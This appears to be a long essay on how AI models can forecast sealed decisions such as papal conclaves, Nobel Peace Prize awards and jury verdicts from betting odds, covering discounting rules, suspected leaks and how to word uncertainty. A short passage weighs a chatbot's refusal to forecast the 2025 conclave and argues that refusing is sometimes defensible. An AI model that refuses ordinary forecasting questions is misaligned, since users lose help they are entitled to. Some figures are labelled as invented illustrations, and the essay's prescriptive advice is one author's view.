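The way a model is given the price also affects its accuracy. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, had GPT-5.1 forecast whether companies would use particular words on their earnings calls. When the price appeared in the prompt as one more fact, the Brier score was 0.167. With instructions to start from the price and revise it in light of the evidence, the score improved to 0.147. The price alone did better than both, at 0.140.

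### Why copying misleads on a conclave

A model that has learned from thousands of ordinary questions has good reason to stay close to the market, because traders usually know things it doesn't. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders considered them nearly settled. Copying those prices is sensible, and a model can learn to do it without considering how the traders know the likely outcome.

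A conclave would do little to change this habit. If a benchmark turned the 2025 conclave into 133 yes-or-no questions, one for each elector, the odds would have an average Brier score of at least 0.0083, against 0.0075 for equal shares. Both scores look excellent because 132 of the 133 answers are no. The gap looked large when the whole conclave counted as one question, but here it is less than a thousandth of a point per question, and it would be negligible in an average over thousands of other questions.

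The same goes for other habits that help on average. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so their system pushes its final probabilities away from 50%, which improved its score on ForecastBench. That adjustment would have raised Parolin's price after the smoke from 68% to 79%.

An assistant should treat betting odds as strong evidence by default, but discount them when the traders had no way to know the result. One way to test whether a model does this is to show it false odds.

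### A discounting rule

A simple way to discount the odds is to average them with an estimate that the assistant made without them:

Estimate = w × odds + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. The assistant should first divide each price by the sum of the prices, so that the odds add up to 100%.

If w is 0.5 and the assistant's own estimate gives every elector an equal share, Parolin falls from 28% to 14.4%, Tagle from 20% to 10.4%, and Prevost from 1% to 0.9%. An elector whom the traders ignored gets 0.4%. After the smoke, Parolin would have stood at 34% instead of 68%. The blended forecast from before the conclave has a Brier score of at least 1.01, which is between the scores for equal shares and for the odds.

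The weight has a useful interpretation. Suppose the real chances match either the odds or the assistant's own estimate, and the assistant thinks there is a probability r that the odds are the right ones. Let D be the squared gap between the two forecasts, summed over the candidates. The expected loss of accuracy, measured by the Brier score, is

Expected loss = r × (1 − w)² × D + (1 − r) × w² × D

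The expected penalty is smallest when w, the weight on the odds, equals r, the assistant's probability that the odds reflect real knowledge. For the conclave, D is at least 0.11, so following the wrong forecast completely would add a penalty of at least 0.11, while splitting the difference would add about 0.03 whichever forecast is right. The truth may also lie between the two forecasts, which is another reason not to rely entirely on either.

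Past questions of the same kind are the best evidence for w when there are enough of them. The table gives the weights that Kim et al. and Alur et al. found by testing combinations on real outcomes.

| Questions | Other forecast in the blend | Weight on the price | Brier score, price alone | Brier score, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 856 earnings-call markets | GPT-5.1, revising the price | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
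| 1,610 forecasts in busy markets on politics, economics and technology | AIA Forecaster | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | AIA Forecaster | 0.14 (0 to 0.58) | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The weight betting odds deserve depends on the quality of the other forecast as well as on the odds. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 by itself, which was good enough that adding the market price did not help. An assistant that has done only a quick search shouldn't use a weight of 0.14 based on that result.

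The weight on betting odds can't be fitted this way for conclaves. If the odds are blended with a forecast that gives every candidate an equal chance, the weight on the odds that gives the best Brier score for 2025 alone is about 0.02. It would have been 1 if Parolin had won. Because a single result can move this weight from one end of the scale to the other, the assistant can't use it to decide how much weight to give the odds at the next conclave.

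The weight is then a matter of judgement, and Silver's checklist is a reasonable guide. The assistant can start at about 0.7, roughly the figure for the busy markets, and go lower for each item a market fails. The most important item is whether knowledge can reach the traders at all, because the others mainly help them use knowledge they already have. The conclave market fails nearly every item, so 0.5 is fairly generous. A weight of 0.3 would put Parolin at 9%, but one reason not to go much lower is that one of the last five favourites, judged by the late odds, did win. For a Federal Reserve decision, 0.9 may be about right unless the assistant has found something the traders have missed.

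### Counting the crowd once

The rule works only if the assistant forms its own estimate independently of the odds. Suppose it first reads newspapers that call Parolin the favourite because of his odds. It puts half its weight on the press and half on equal shares, and arrives at about 14%. Then it opens Polymarket, sees 28%, and averages again. It gets 21%, which gives the crowd a weight of 0.75 instead of the intended 0.5. If the user then mentions the odds and the assistant adjusts once more, Parolin rises to 25% and the crowd's weight to 0.875, leaving little of the discount.

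In the earnings-call study, too, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the market price before combining its answer with that price, so the market's actual weight was more than 70%.

The cleanest solution is for the assistant to write down its own estimate before looking at any odds, using only the rules, the list of electors, base rates and first-hand evidence. It should set aside articles that quote the odds, or that call someone a front-runner without saying how the reporter knows. When it averages its estimate with the crowd's, it should count a shortlist from the press as part of the crowd's estimate, along with the odds.

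Sometimes the order is out of the assistant's hands, because the user's first message contains the odds or every article repeats them. It can then estimate how much of its own forecast already comes from the crowd. If that share is c and it wants the crowd to have a total weight of W, it should use

w = (W − c) / (1 − c)

When half of the forecast already reflects the crowd and the target is 0.5, w is zero, and the assistant should keep its forecast unchanged. If c is larger than W, the formula gives a negative weight because press coverage has already moved the forecast too far towards the crowd, and the assistant should move back towards equal shares. The share c will be a rough guess. A number the model has seen may also bias its estimate despite efforts to ignore it, an effect known as anchoring, so a fresh estimate from a copy of the model that hasn't seen the odds is safer than a later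 correction.

Odds from several markets also count as one crowd's forecast. Polymarket, Kalshi and the bookmakers had the same favourite in 2025, but this agreement isn't independent evidence, because their customers read the same news and can see one another's prices. The assistant can average the three sets of odds to reduce distortions from fees and thin trading, then apply w once, to the average.

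## What to make of a sudden jump in the odds

It makes sense to discount betting odds that have drifted for weeks on gossip and press coverage. Odds that jump severalfold overnight are harder to judge, because somebody may have found out the result. The Nobel Peace Prize has had two such jumps in two years, both on the night before the announcement, and only the first of the two candidates won.

### Machado in 2025 and Navalnaya in 2026

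Bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado to win the Nobel Peace Prize surged shortly after midnight, Norwegian time, on 10 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025). Akkan and Bakken (2026) reported in *Hvem kan vinne når Trump ikke vinner?*, for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, that her chance on Polymarket rose from 3.74% to 72.9%. The rise took less than two hours, and the committee named her the winner later that morning.

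The Norwegian Nobel Institute, which supports the committee, held an inquiry with help from one of the country's intelligence agencies. AFP's *Nobel Institute Confirms Leak of Peace Prize Winner* reports that the institute was certain somebody had illegally acquired information about the decision, but could not establish how, or whether the culprit was a private or a state actor. The institute found and fixed weaknesses in its computer systems. Kristian Berg Harpviken, its director, told Reuters that "the digital domain still is the main suspect", in remarks carried by Shepparton News. He had first blamed a criminal who wanted to make money, but by January 2026 he was no longer sure whether the aim was profit or damage to the prize.

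In 2026 Yulia Navalnaya, the widow of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, rose from 5% to 45% on Polymarket within minutes, again in the night before the announcement. The prize went to Navi Pillay. Akkan and Bakken note that it was uncertain whether anyone had nominated Navalnaya. They give no cause for the jump, and nobody seems to have explained it publicly since.

Pillay was at most a long shot on both exchanges, and they may not have listed her at all. Kalshi View's *2026 Nobel Peace Prize winner* (2026) shows Kalshi's top twenty names late on 6 October. She isn't among them, and the lowest was at 1%. She is also missing from the top twelve in a 9 October copy of Polymarket's *Nobel Peace Prize Winner 2026*, which has Navalnaya at 25.9% and the twelfth name at 2%.

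Those twelve prices add up to about 92%, which left very little for the rest of the 287 candidates. An earlier copy of the market, in Accrue's *Nobel Peace Prize Winner 2026*, helps to explain why. It lists twenty candidates, not including Pillay, and the contract on "any other person or organization" was closed. Someone who had learned that an unlisted person would win could have bet against the listed names, but the prices would not have shown who the winner was. The absence of a jump in the odds is therefore poor evidence that nothing has leaked.

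### Reading the new price as a mixture

Suppose the buyer behind a jump either knows the result or knows nothing useful, and let q be the chance that the buyer knows. If the buyer knows, the candidate will win. If not, the candidate's chance is the same as before the jump:

New price = q + (1 − q) × old price

q = (new price − old price) / (1 − old price)

For Machado, q is (0.729 − 0.037) / (1 − 0.037), or 0.72. For Navalnaya, it is 0.42. So traders were betting as if there was a 72% chance that someone knew about Machado and a 42% chance that someone knew about Navalnaya. They had not measured either chance, and an assistant can use a different q.

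It should also use its own earlier estimate instead of the old price. Suppose it had given Navalnaya 3%, nine other favourites 3% each and "someone else" 70%. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer knows the result, Navalnaya rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. Everyone else's share shrinks by a fifth, so "someone else" falls to 56%, which still leaves more than half of the probability for people like Pillay.

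The announcement then gives strong evidence about whether there was a leak. A buyer who picked Machado without inside knowledge would have been right about 3.7% of the time, and a buyer who knew the result would always have been right, so her win was about 27 times as likely if there was a leak. Someone who had put the chance of a leak at only 30% during the night should have raised it to 92% once she won. The institute's certainty seems to rest on similar reasoning, since its spokesman inferred the leak from the large bets that several people had placed hours before the announcement. In 2026, by contrast, Navalnaya lost, so whoever started the buying did not know the result, though they may have believed a false rumour.

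Ignoring both jumps would have been a bad policy. The table gives Brier scores (from 0 to 1, lower is better) for three forecasts of whether the candidate whose odds jumped would win.

| Forecast | Machado, 2025 | Navalnaya, 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old price | 0.927 | 0.003 | 0.465 |
| Go halfway to the new price | 0.380 | 0.063 | 0.221 |
| Accept the new price | 0.073 | 0.203 | 0.138 |

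Accepting the new price did best on average, but two jumps are too few to show how often such buyers know something about the result. There is also reason to expect the next jump to be less informative than Machado's.

### Copying and manipulation

The formula assumes that a jump comes from one buyer. But in 2025, according to Harpviken, an initial bet on Machado quickly grew to $2.2 million as others followed. Those others could have bought without any information about the committee, just because they thought the first buyer might have some. The size of the jump therefore partly reflects how suspicious other traders were.

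By 2026 they had good reason to be suspicious, because everyone in the market could remember Machado. A modest purchase of any plausible name late on 8 October could have set off the same rush. To see how much this matters, suppose that before 2025 there was a 5% chance of a leak in any given year, that a leak would cause an overnight jump 80% of the time, and that without a leak a jump would happen 2% of the time. Then

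P(leak, given a jump) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 68%

If better security cuts the chance of a leak to 3%, while traders looking for a second Machado raise the rate of false jumps to 10%, the same calculation gives 20%. These inputs are invented, but some decline is hard to avoid because people react to weaker versions of a signal once it is famous.

Traders who copy others also make manipulation profitable. Someone might buy 100,000 contracts on a candidate at an average of 15 cents, making it look as if the result had leaked. If copiers then drive the price up to 45 cents, the manipulator can sell to them on the way up at an average of 30 cents and make $15,000, whoever wins the prize. Someone who wanted to embarrass the committee might even accept a loss. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026, but an innocent rumour, manipulation and a real leak can all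 move the price in the same way.

An assistant that has only the chart could reasonably move its forecast about halfway to the new price, which for Navalnaya means 25%. That is a better forecast than 45% if her real chance was below 35%, which corresponds to a q of about 0.32. A chance below 35% seems more likely than not after 2025, although the next jump could easily prove this wrong.

### What an assistant can check

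A few minutes of searching can often move q away from this starting point.

| Check | Makes a leak more likely | Makes a leak less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Had the group decided? | Yes, and the result was only waiting to be announced | No, members were still voting or had not met |
| Who traded, and at what price? | Large early purchases at low prices, held until the end | Small purchases after the price had moved, or a first buyer who soon sold |
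| Did other markets move? | Buying began elsewhere before traders there could copy | Other markets saw the jump and stayed put |
| Does anyone report the result? | A named reporter explains how the source knows, or publishes a document | Articles mention only the odds |

The first thing to check is the date of the decision, because a jump before then can't come from a leak of the result. The committee held its last meeting of 2025 on Monday 6 October, four days before the announcement, according to L'Orient Today's *Nobel peace committee had last meeting on Monday* (2025), so there was already a result to leak when Machado's price moved. Earlier swings in the same market came before that meeting and look less like leaks of the result. The Prediction Report's *Nobel Peace Prize winner announced on October 10* (2025) describes Navalnaya peaking at 25% in July and Sudan's Emergency Response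 Rooms, a network of volunteer aid groups, at 28% on 21 September, and neither won.

A swing may also have an obvious public cause. Mark Carney briefly became Kalshi's favourite on 28 September 2026 after publicly standing up to Donald Trump, according to Prediction News' *Kalshi traders briefly favor Carney for Nobel Peace Prize over Trump* (2026). Eight days later he was at 1.6%. Once the committee has chosen, news about a candidate can't change the result. L'Orient Today quotes the historian Asle Sveen making this point about the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, agreed two days after the committee's last meeting. If a candidate's price jumps after the decision and that person has just been in the headlines, the headlines are a good explanation for the buying, but they don't make a win more likely.

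An assistant can look at the buyers in Polymarket's public record of trades, but it should be careful about what it infers. Blockworks' *Polymarket bets trigger Nobel leak probe in Norway* (2025) reports that one account put about $70,000 on Machado within hours of the announcement and made about $30,000. If the account held its contracts to the end, it paid an average of about 70 cents for each contract that returned $1, so it did most of its buying after the price had risen. A trader copying earlier buyers would leave that record, but so would an insider who arrived late or whose own purchases had pushed the price up.

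US prosecutors charged a soldier over bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the soldier allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000. The soldier therefore paid roughly 8 cents or less for each dollar received. Cheap early purchases like these are much harder to explain as copying, though luck can still explain them.

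Luck is easily mistaken for knowledge because people notice suspicious bets after they have won. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had bet on long shots. If each wallet had made a single bet with a 5% chance of winning, about 618 would have won by luck. The study flagged 152 wallets in military markets as suspicious. A wallet's full history can also clear it of suspicion. *The New York Times* raised questions about a trader's winning bets on US Senate races in November 2026. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, Abrams (2026) examined that trader's other bets and found that they suggested different explanations. An assistant should look for losing bets of the same kind before it treats a winning streak as evidence of knowledge.

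A matching jump in another market is weaker confirmation than one would hope. If Kalshi follows Polymarket within minutes, its traders may just be reacting to Polymarket's price. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes this kind of imitation around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, when large traders and automated accounts rushed to take the same positions as suspected insiders. It is more informative when the other market doesn't follow, because its traders passed up the chance to buy what might have been a near-certain winner at a low price.

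The other candidates' prices offer a similar test. If there is a 42% chance that somebody knows Navalnaya has won, every rival should fall to 58% of its old price. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms stood at 16% on Kalshi on 6 October and at 13.6% in the Polymarket copy from 9 October, which is 85% of the earlier figure. Mykola Kuleba, who runs the charity Save Ukraine, had risen from 11% to 17.4%. The comparison is rough because it mixes two exchanges and two days, but it suggests that by 9 October traders had become much less confident that somebody knew the result, or had never been as confident as the peak implied.

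### Leaks that did not need a market

A report that explains where its information came from can be much stronger evidence than any market price. In May 2022, Politico published a draft opinion showing a majority of the US Supreme Court ready to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling on abortion. Chief Justice John Roberts confirmed the next day that the draft was authentic but said it was not a final decision. A justice could still have switched sides, so a forecast of 90 or 95% would have been better than certainty. The court overturned *Roe* in late June. Its investigation failed to identify the source of the leak, but that didn't matter to forecasters because the draft was genuine.

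Two years later, in June 2024, the court briefly posted an opinion about emergency abortions in Idaho on its website by accident. Bloomberg obtained a copy, which left very little to forecast, and the court issued the decision the following day with the same outcome.

A message from an official source can still be wrong, however. On the evening of the 2013 conclave, the Italian bishops' conference emailed journalists its congratulations to Angelo Scola on becoming pope, but the cardinals had elected Jorge Bergoglio. The conference had no access to the votes and had apparently prepared a text for the man it expected to win. An assistant has to ask how a source could know the result, even when the source is a respectable organisation. The traders who set Parolin's price after the white smoke in 2025 had no way to know it either.

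### Whether to mention a suspected leak

If a user asks on the morning of the announcement who will win the Peace Prize, an assistant should usually mention a jump like Navalnaya's. The jump is public and relevant, and the user will probably see it anyway. Leaving it out would also make the forecast hard to understand, since the jump is the only reason the assistant raised one candidate's chances from 3% to 22%.

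How an assistant describes a jump in the odds matters more than whether it mentions one. It can report that "her price rose from 5% to 45% overnight, and the cause is unknown," which is a fact about the market. It should say "the winner has leaked" only if it has a document or a source who could know, because that is a claim about the committee, and in 2026 it would have been false. It should also give the old price and the time of the new one, because a jump can fade within hours. It should not accuse an individual trader of a crime just because they won a bet.

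An assistant should be more cautious about juries than about prizes. It should not help a user find out how English jurors voted, since even asking a juror this is an offence. Repeating a supposed leak while the jury is still out could also harm the defendant.

Repetition can make a false jump bigger. Suppose a rumour lifts a candidate by 20 points, and every point that newspapers and assistants report attracts enough buyers to add another half point. The total rise is then

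20 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40 points

Part of the final rise comes from people reacting to reports of the rise, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. An assistant that reports the rise to many people can add to it, and may then find the higher price in its next search. On the morning of the 2026 announcement, NRK mentioned the surprise favourite in the introduction to its article. Articles like that one only repeat the price, so an assistant should adjust its forecast for the jump once, however many of them it finds.

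## What the assistant should say to the user

An assistant can have a sensible estimate and still mislead the user with its wording. If it thinks Pietro Parolin has a 15% chance of becoming pope, it can truthfully write that "Parolin is the strongest contender" or that "Parolin will probably lose." Many readers would take the first sentence as a prediction that he will win.

### What chatbots said before the 2025 conclave

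Two days after Pope Francis died, AFP asked four chatbots who would succeed him (*Asked to predict the next pope, AI bots hedge bets*, 2025). Grok and Gemini picked Parolin, and ChatGPT picked Luis Antonio Tagle. Mistral's chatbot refused to guess and recommended "reliable news sources". All four stressed that the outcome was hard to forecast, and ChatGPT added that its pick was "not a prediction in the crystal ball sense".

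For the Euronews article *Who will be the next pope?*, Desmarais put that question to five chatbots just before the conclave, and three of them gave percentages. ChatGPT gave Tagle about 35%. Gemini 1.5 gave Parolin up to 30%. Grok-2 gave Parolin 31% and Tagle 22%, and cited Polymarket as its source. All three first warned that the cardinals could easily choose somebody they had not listed. The cardinals did so when they elected Robert Prevost, who is not among the 14 cardinals the article mentions the chatbots bringing up.

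The warnings were correct but not much use, because "the conclave is unpredictable" fits a 35% chance for Tagle as well as a 5% chance. They also didn't make the numbers more accurate. If ChatGPT's other 65% had been split equally among the remaining electors, its forecast would have had a log score of 7.67 and a Brier score of 1.12. Giving every elector an equal chance would have scored 7.06 and 0.99, which is better on both. A forecast that reflected the warning would have given Tagle a lower probability.

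The chatbots' agreement on Parolin and Tagle also added little. They had learned from much the same text, some could read the same news, and the same two men were the bettors' favourites. If the correlation between the chatbots' errors was 0.8, which is only a guess, three chatbots gave about as much information as 1.15 independent forecasters.

These systems are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time of the exercise, from the product in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. There has been no conclave since the exercise, so nobody has been able to repeat it with newer models before knowing the result.

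### Four ways to answer

Declining to forecast can be defensible, because an assistant with millions of users can turn a weak guess into something that newspapers repeat. But Mistral's chatbot sent people to news coverage that was calling Parolin the front-runner, which probably left them more confident than a careful forecast would have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice" and a violation of its honesty norms. An assistant that declines to pick a winner because the evidence is thin isn't being cowardly, but its silence is harder to defend if it also withholds the evidence that does exist.

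Naming the favourite answers the user's question, and if the assistant's estimates are right, no other name would be correct more often. That answer would still be wrong about 85% of the time. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and saying only "Parolin is the leading candidate" arguably misleads in both ways.

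When an assistant quotes market odds, the user can check the figure, and on most subjects it will be better than the assistant's own. But the user can't tell whether the assistant agrees with the odds, and they can go out of date quickly, as Parolin's did when the white smoke appeared. Grok-2 helpfully named Polymarket as its source, but a user also needed to know that the traders couldn't see what was happening in the chapel. Odds work better as a second number, next to the assistant's own estimate, which discounts them.

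The fourth option is to spread the probability over the candidates and explain the basis. Someone who asks who will be pope and gets 133 names with about 1% each learns almost nothing, and may suspect that the assistant is indirectly refusing to answer. That complaint is fair if the assistant prints the whole list, or if it answers every question this way, including one about an interest rate decision that officials have clearly signaled.

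For a conclave, though, a nearly flat forecast can change what people do. Suppose a television editor wants a profile of the new pope ready to broadcast. Under the earlier forecast for 2025, preparing one profile gives a 15% chance of having the right man, preparing 20 gives 55%, and reaching 90% would take 108. The editor would do better to prepare a short template and keep a researcher on call, but that wouldn't be obvious to an editor told only that Parolin is the front-runner.

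A forecast can also be very uncertain on one question and useful on another. The assistant can't say much about who will win the conclave, but it can say that the conclave will probably end within two or three days. For a user who is just curious, one sentence may be enough: "It's wide open, and even the favourite has only about a 15% chance."

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. By that standard, ChatGPT's 35% for Tagle was probably too confident. An assistant that has followed a strong prosecution case should convey more confidence than it does by saying only that "juries are unpredictable".

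OpenAI's guidance has changed recently. Its *Model Spec* (2025) listed predictions among the causes of uncertainty and called for clearer warnings when a mistake would harm the user more. It also ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

That order has an awkward consequence for a conclave. OpenAI gave no points, but suppose the five results are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If a candidate has probability p of winning, then

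Hedged name = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Confident name = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Both are negative when p is below 50%. Naming Parolin with a hedge, at 15%, is worth −0.7, so saying nothing would be better. But the assistant could also say "Nobody has more than about a 15% chance", which can be an accurate account of the evidence whoever wins.

The 2025 version did not recommend empty hedging either. One of its examples is a question about why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI marked one answer, which only called the matter speculation, as a violation. It approved another that gave the reported reasons and noted that neither company had confirmed them. An answer about a closed committee could follow the same pattern.

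Its default on numbers works less well for forecasting. The model was supposed to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. But a user who reads "I think it will be Parolin" can't tell that Parolin has only a 15% chance.

OpenAI has updated the document several times since then, so nobody should cite the default on percentages as current policy. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the new version drops most of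 the style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. A sealed vote is one of the difficult cases, because the assistant has to be both useful and honest about its doubt.

Models also don't always follow their published rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole Spec, using another model to grade the responses. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from following instructions to tone, so they don't show how well any model expresses doubt.

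### How readers take words and numbers

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports that used terms such as "very likely", which the reports defined as a probability above 90%. People tended to read these terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, but they read them more accurately when a numerical range appeared beside the words. An assistant should therefore say "unlikely, about 15%" rather than just "unlikely" or "about 15%".

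Users can also misread a probability. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in 2020 that Americans became more certain who would win an election when they saw a candidate's chance of winning instead of the expected share of the vote, and that some people confused the two. A user could similarly take "15% for Parolin" to mean that he will get about 20 of the conclave's 133 votes. The assistant can prevent this by saying "a 15% chance of becoming pope."

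An assistant may be able to admit doubt without losing much of its users' trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how admitting uncertainty affected trust in news about figures such as unemployment, including in an experiment on the BBC News website. It reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the writer expressed the uncertainty in words instead of a numerical range. However, those figures were estimates of existing facts, and people may expect something different from a forecast.

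Experiments suggest that people can benefit from trusting a language model slightly less. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Five paragraphs on Parolin's diplomatic career could likewise make a user more confident in a forecast without improving it, so an assistant with little evidence should probably keep its answer short.

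### Sample answers

A good answer starts with the estimate. It then gives the basis, says whose odds it is quoting and from when, names what outsiders can't know, and tells the user when to expect the result. All of this fits in a short paragraph. Suppose a user asks on the morning of 7 May 2025 who the next pope will be. This is a poor answer:

> Conclaves are hard to predict, but many observers see Cardinal Pietro Parolin as the front-runner because of his diplomatic experience and his years as the Vatican's secretary of state.

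The user learns one name and has no idea how likely it is. This one is better:

> The favourite probably won't become pope. I'd give Pietro Parolin about a 15% chance, more than anyone else. Another 19 well-known cardinals share about 40%, and the rest goes to people who get little press. Betting sites have Parolin at about 28% this morning, but the bettors can't see how the cardinals will vote. Neither can I, so my figure is partly a judgement call. Voting starts this afternoon. The last two conclaves ended on the second day, so there may well be a result by tomorrow evening.

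For a verdict, take the earlier worked example of a felony trial in a large American city. An assistant could fail the user by writing "The evidence is overwhelming, so expect a guilty verdict", or by writing that nobody can predict a jury. It could write this instead:

> A conviction on the main charge is likely, at a little under 80%. I'd put acquittal at about 14% and a trial that ends without a verdict at about 8%. In large US counties, juries that reach a verdict convict almost four times as often as they acquit. The prosecution's evidence also sounds strong, but I've only read the coverage, and the jurors heard the witnesses. I haven't found any betting odds on this trial. The jury has no deadline.

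The figure for conviction could reasonably be several points higher or lower, so "a little under 80%" is more honest than "78.2%".

The Peace Prize shows how a poor answer can consist entirely of facts. On 8 October 2026, the day before the announcement, an assistant could have written:

> Donald Trump is a serious contender this year. The leaders of Cambodia, Israel and Pakistan all say they have nominated him.

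The leaders did say that, but nominations are weak evidence. A better answer would have been:

> I think there's about a 70% chance that the winner will be someone who isn't on the lists of favourites, and around a 3% chance for each of the ten names that come up most. There are 287 candidates, and the committee keeps their names secret. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms were at 16% on Kalshi on 6 October, but I know of no sign that the traders have learned anything about the decision. The committee has probably already made its choice and will announce it tomorrow morning.

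"Someone else" may disappoint the user, but it would have been right, since Navi Pillay won.

### Harder requests

When a user writes "just give me one name", the assistant should give one: "Parolin, but he'll probably lose (about 15%)." Refusing would be unhelpful, and the caveat takes two seconds to read. If the user only needs an entry for an office sweepstake, the name alone is fine, because everyone understands that it is a guess. The favourite may not be the best entry, though. If eight colleagues have already picked Parolin and the winners split the pot, a ninth who picks him can expect 0.15/9, or 1.7%, of it. Picking a cardinal with a 2.1% chance whom nobody else has chosen gives an expected share of 2.1%.

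If a user is about to bet, the assistant should explain the arithmetic. A contract on Parolin that costs 28 cents and pays a dollar is worth 15 cents if his chance is 15%, so the buyer loses almost half the stake on average. The opposite bet may then look attractive, since it costs 72 cents and would be worth 85. The assistant shouldn't hide this, but it should say that the gap depends on its own judgement of how little the traders know, and that it has no record of beating conclave markets. It should also ask how much money is at stake, because even by its own estimate, a user who bets $7,200 against Parolin has a 15% chance of losing all of it.

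A defendant's mother who asks "Is he coming home?" may not want a percentage. Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which a person with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing the chance that a treatment will work, and Claude may need to find out gently what that person wants to know. The assistant could ask the mother whether she would like an estimate or would rather talk through what happens after each verdict. If she wants the estimate, the assistant should give her the same number it would give anyone else and remind her that her son's lawyer has seen the jury and the assistant hasn't. It can truthfully add that there is about a one-in-five chance that this jury won't convict him, as long as it explains that a trial without a verdict can lead to another trial.

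The assistant should not comfort the mother with a false prediction. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI counted "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a violation, even though it was kindly meant. In the approved reply, the assistant said it couldn't predict her response and offered to help the user think it through. An assistant can do more for the mother because trials have base rates.

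A journalist who wants a quotable number will probably drop any caveats around it, so the assistant can put the uncertainty in the quotable sentence itself. "No cardinal has better than about a one-in-six chance" is harder to turn into a misleading headline than "Parolin leads with 15%." The assistant should also say where the number came from. If a newspaper had reported Grok-2's 22% for Tagle as the view of an AI, it would have been printing Polymarket's odds, and another assistant could then have found the article and counted the same odds again. A journalist who wants to know how stable the estimate is can ask the question in several new conversations and publish the range.

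Sometimes the result has already been announced, but only after the model's training ended. Claude and DeepSeek told Desmarais that Francis was still pope. When she corrected DeepSeek, it treated his death as a possible "hypothetical scenario". Almost six months after the election, National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* (2025) found ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek still denying that there was a Pope Leo XIV. ChatGPT told one user that anyone who mentioned him was joking, confused or misinformed, and told another that Francis had resigned and was living quietly in a Vatican monastery. Gemini and the search engine Perplexity answered correctly, and ChatGPT corrected itself once the reporter asked it to search the web.

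The model behind those ChatGPT answers had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so it was about 16 months out of date. Since 1903 the Church has changed popes about once every 12 years, which gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of a change in any 16-month period. Francis was 87 at the cutoff, so the chance was higher even before a user said that there was a new pope. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, but in this case the users' premise was true and the model was relying on an outdated one.

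An assistant asked about a sealed vote should check today's date and search for a result before forecasting. If it can't search, it can say when its information ends and that the vote may have happened since. If the user says the result is out, the assistant should treat that as probably true and not present an old forecast as if the vote were still to come.

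## Training a model to be unsure when it should be

An assistant can word its answers well and still mislead people if its model produces 60% where the evidence supports 15%. Developers can address this in the model's instructions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) told their model to "widen uncertainty" when the news it had was insufficient. Developers can also train the model by scoring many of its forecasts and adjusting it towards whatever scored well, so what it learns depends on how the forecasts are scored.

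### Why honest doubt pays

Suppose an event has a real chance q and the model forecasts p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The expected squared error is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

As with the earlier formula for several outcomes, the best forecast is the real chance, q. If q is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0.6. The average penalty for ruling the event out is also 0.30, so a model does worse if it rounds an unlikely event down to zero.

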